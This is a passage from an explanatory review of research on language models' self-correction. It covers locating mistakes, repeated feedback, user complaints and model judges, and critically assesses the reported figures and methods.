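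| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of a mistake clearly improved correction. This result can't show that the model became better at detecting mistakes, because people had already found them. The paper's title also overstates the model's success at correction, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. Restarting from a random step produced between 29% and 59% of the improvement, so some of it came from trying again.

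The program also made some right answers wrong, because it revised any solution with a mistaken step, including those that still ended correctly. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the task of tracking swapped objects, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

When the researchers deliberately replaced some of the mistake locations with wrong ones, gains still outweighed losses on most tasks as long as roughly 60% to 70% remained correct. They also trained a small model to find mistakes, but it located only 6% to 38% of them on tasks it hadn't trained on.

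All five tasks involve logic or calculation, and each question contains everything needed to answer it. A model can therefore go back and redo a bad step, but there is no earlier step to redo when it gets a birthplace wrong. The two small models in Tsui's study rarely corrected real factual errors, even when the blind spot for their own errors didn't apply.

### Giving the solution and asking for the mistake

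Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, reversed this arrangement. They gave models the correct solution to a mathematics problem and asked for the first wrong step in someone else's attempt. They used 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 attempts at harder ones. The paper calls them all student solutions, although language models wrote the attempts at the harder problems.

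Models worked with no solution, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's attempt. The model first made this corrected version by using the reference to repair the attempt while staying close to the student's method. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which four of the six models named exactly the right step.

| Model | Easier, no solution | Easier, reference | Easier, corrected attempt | Harder, no solution | Harder, reference | Harder, corrected attempt |
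|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing a step at random would be correct 18.3% of the time on the easier set and 9.5% on the harder one. Most of the models could therefore find many of the errors, despite the paper's title. But even when given the reference, they missed more than a third of the errors on the easier set and at least half on the harder one.

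The reference solution may be hard to use because it often solves the problem differently from the student. In the paper's example, the student introduces an unknown, x, and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and does not use x. A model has to work out which steps correspond before it can find the student's error. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was how closely the solution given to the model resembled the student's work up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself made very little difference.

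A known answer can mislead, as it did with Qwen2.5 72B Math. The model solved the problems well, but when it tried to correct a student's attempt, it often left the mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right final answer. Comparing the attempt with this "correction" then did not reveal the mistake.

Every attempt in the test contained a mistake, so the scores measure only how well the models located it. A model that only detected a difference between the final answer and the reference would have failed. The researchers didn't compare the models with people, and all six models date from 2024. Comparison is also much easier for short factual answers such as "Ireland" and "Scotland", which have no steps to line up.

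### Repeated hints

One correction may not be enough, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten chances to revise a wrong answer. The simplest feedback was "The answer is wrong!" For the strongest feedback, GPT-4.1 mini saw the right answer and wrote advice on how to reach it, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the advice. The models, from the Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 families, usually improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers describe this levelling off as resistance to feedback.

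Two of the nine datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, test factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the reasons Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got some trivia questions wrong after ten rounds of feedback. It attributed 72% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and 25% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classifications 96% of the time in a check across the datasets.

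"Resistance" may be the wrong word for much of the 72%, because the model may not have known the right answer. Good advice can show a model that it has named the wrong person, but it can't supply a name the model never learned, and the filter removed any name that gave the answer away. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link on PopQA between accuracy and the popularity of a question's subject. That counts somewhat against missing knowledge as the explanation, although popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows.

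The multiple-choice tests give better evidence that models don't make full use of a label. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those were wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% after up to ten rounds of being told only that it was wrong. A program that crossed out each rejected option would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt. When the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and discarded those the model had already given, accuracy improved on every test they tried but still fell short of what they thought possible.

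### Corrections from users

Chatbot users often object to answers without being asked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used planted errors and real complaints to test whether such objections help.

To plant errors, Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each of o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. One swapped cause and effect, one left out something essential, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. For example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database could lose the condition "inactive" and so delete every user. People checked 64 of the faulty answers and judged 92% of them clearly wrong.

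Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B then revised each answer twice, once with a short user comment explaining the fix and once with a prompt that only asked for a better response and didn't mention an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and it saw the explanation of the fix in both cases.

The real complaints came from 1,000 conversations in a public collection. The researchers removed complaints about matters of taste, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it to be vegan. The table's last column shows how far feedback reduced the number of unfixed problems.

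| Problems | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Fall in unfixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B, figures in the text | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B, figures in the tables | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for Qwen3 8B on the planted errors. The ones in its tables are probably right, because they match the average over the four kinds of error. Feedback removed a similar share of the planted errors that each model would have left without it, and on real complaints it removed a larger share for Gemini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the smaller model benefits more, which is true when the gain is measured in percentage points.

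Gemini's 86.3% without feedback is high for a model that hadn't been told about an error, but it doesn't measure self-judgement because o3 wrote the answers. Gemini had also planted the errors itself, as the models did in Kadotani and colleagues' test, and it may have fixed some without noticing them, as in Li's experiment.

The results for real complaints are less certain. The judge assessed whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which only one of the two revisers had read. If a user wrote only "That is incorrect", the judge had no explanation of the fix to check the revision against. People who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with them strongly for the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but weakly for the real complaints (0.24, on 63 cases).

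Weak agreement could mean that the benefit is exaggerated, if the judge's mistakes favoured the revision that visibly responded to the complaint. Random mistakes would instead shrink the measured difference between the two revisions. So the planted errors are good evidence that feedback helps, while the 19-point and 27-point gains in real conversations are rough estimates.

### How much the feedback has to say

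When a user's comment includes the fix, the model has little left to work out. To measure how much a bare label helps, the researchers also tested comments that only identified the problem and comments that only marked the answer wrong, such as "Nope." They tested each of these two types on 400 of the planted errors.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, main results | Gemini 3 Flash, appendix | Qwen3 8B |
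|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 81.7% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 84.9% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | – | 80.8% |

The results for Gemini differ between the main text and the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain why. In both, the kinds of feedback rank in the same order, and telling the model only that it is wrong adds about 3 percentage points. In the main results, that is about a third of the gain from the full explanation, for both Gemini and Qwen. The rest of the gain comes from information about what the error was or how to fix it.

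Telling a model only that its answer is wrong may not always help. In the appendix, Gemini fixed 84.8% of the answers with cause and effect swapped when given no feedback, and 79.6% when told only that the answer was wrong. Each group had about 100 answers, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance. For the other three kinds of error, the same comment raised the share fixed by about 6 points.

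None of these tests shows what happens when the label is false. Every planted answer contained an error, so the label "wrong" was always correct, and a model that changed its answer after any objection would not have been penalized. Users also make mistakes, and Huang and colleagues mention earlier work in which misleading feedback easily swayed models. A fair test would include correct answers that a user wrongly rejects and count how many the model abandons.

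### When a judge prefers the unfixed answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suspected that some earlier research had found user feedback unhelpful because of the models used as judges. They took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions without the user's comment, and asked which was better.

| Problems | Reviser | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
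|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

In the real conversations, the judge chose the only answer that had fixed the problem in just 34% to 54% of cases. These are the paper's most striking figures but also its least reliable, because the same judge model had decided which answers counted as fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with people's.

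Suppose that both of Gemini's revisions fixed the error in 700 of the 1,000 conversations, and that 10% of the judge's verdicts on them were wrong at random. In about 63 of those 700, the judge would pass the revision made with feedback and wrongly fail the other, so it would seem that only feedback had fixed the error (700 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the judge had preferred the supposedly unfixed answer in all 63, it would still have chosen the fixed answer in only 48% of the remaining cases. But if 20% of its verdicts were wrong, there would be 112 such cases, and the 48% would rise to 71%. The 34% could therefore mean that the judge chose poorly between answers, misjudged which ones were fixed, or both.

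The result for Gemini's planted errors is more reliable, because the errors were known and people mostly agreed with the judge about which revisions had removed them. On these errors, Gemini chose a revision that still contained the error 39% of the time.

When two answers differed only in the planted error, the judge could usually detect it, preferring o3's original answer to the faulty copy in 97% to 99% of cases. Two revisions differ in many other ways. Without feedback, the revisers made more changes to tone and layout and fewer to content, and the researchers think the judge preferred these revisions for their polish. They couldn't check its preferences against people's because their annotators found the answers too long and too specialised to compare.

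Polish is probably only part of the explanation, because the judge also did worse on errors that a similar model couldn't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the planted error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Qwen chose correctly between its own revisions in 67.6% of such pairs, compared with 80.8% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a small early test on a third reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, however, the judge chose the fixed answer 95% of the time when feedback had made the difference, though feedback raised the fix rate by only 6 points.
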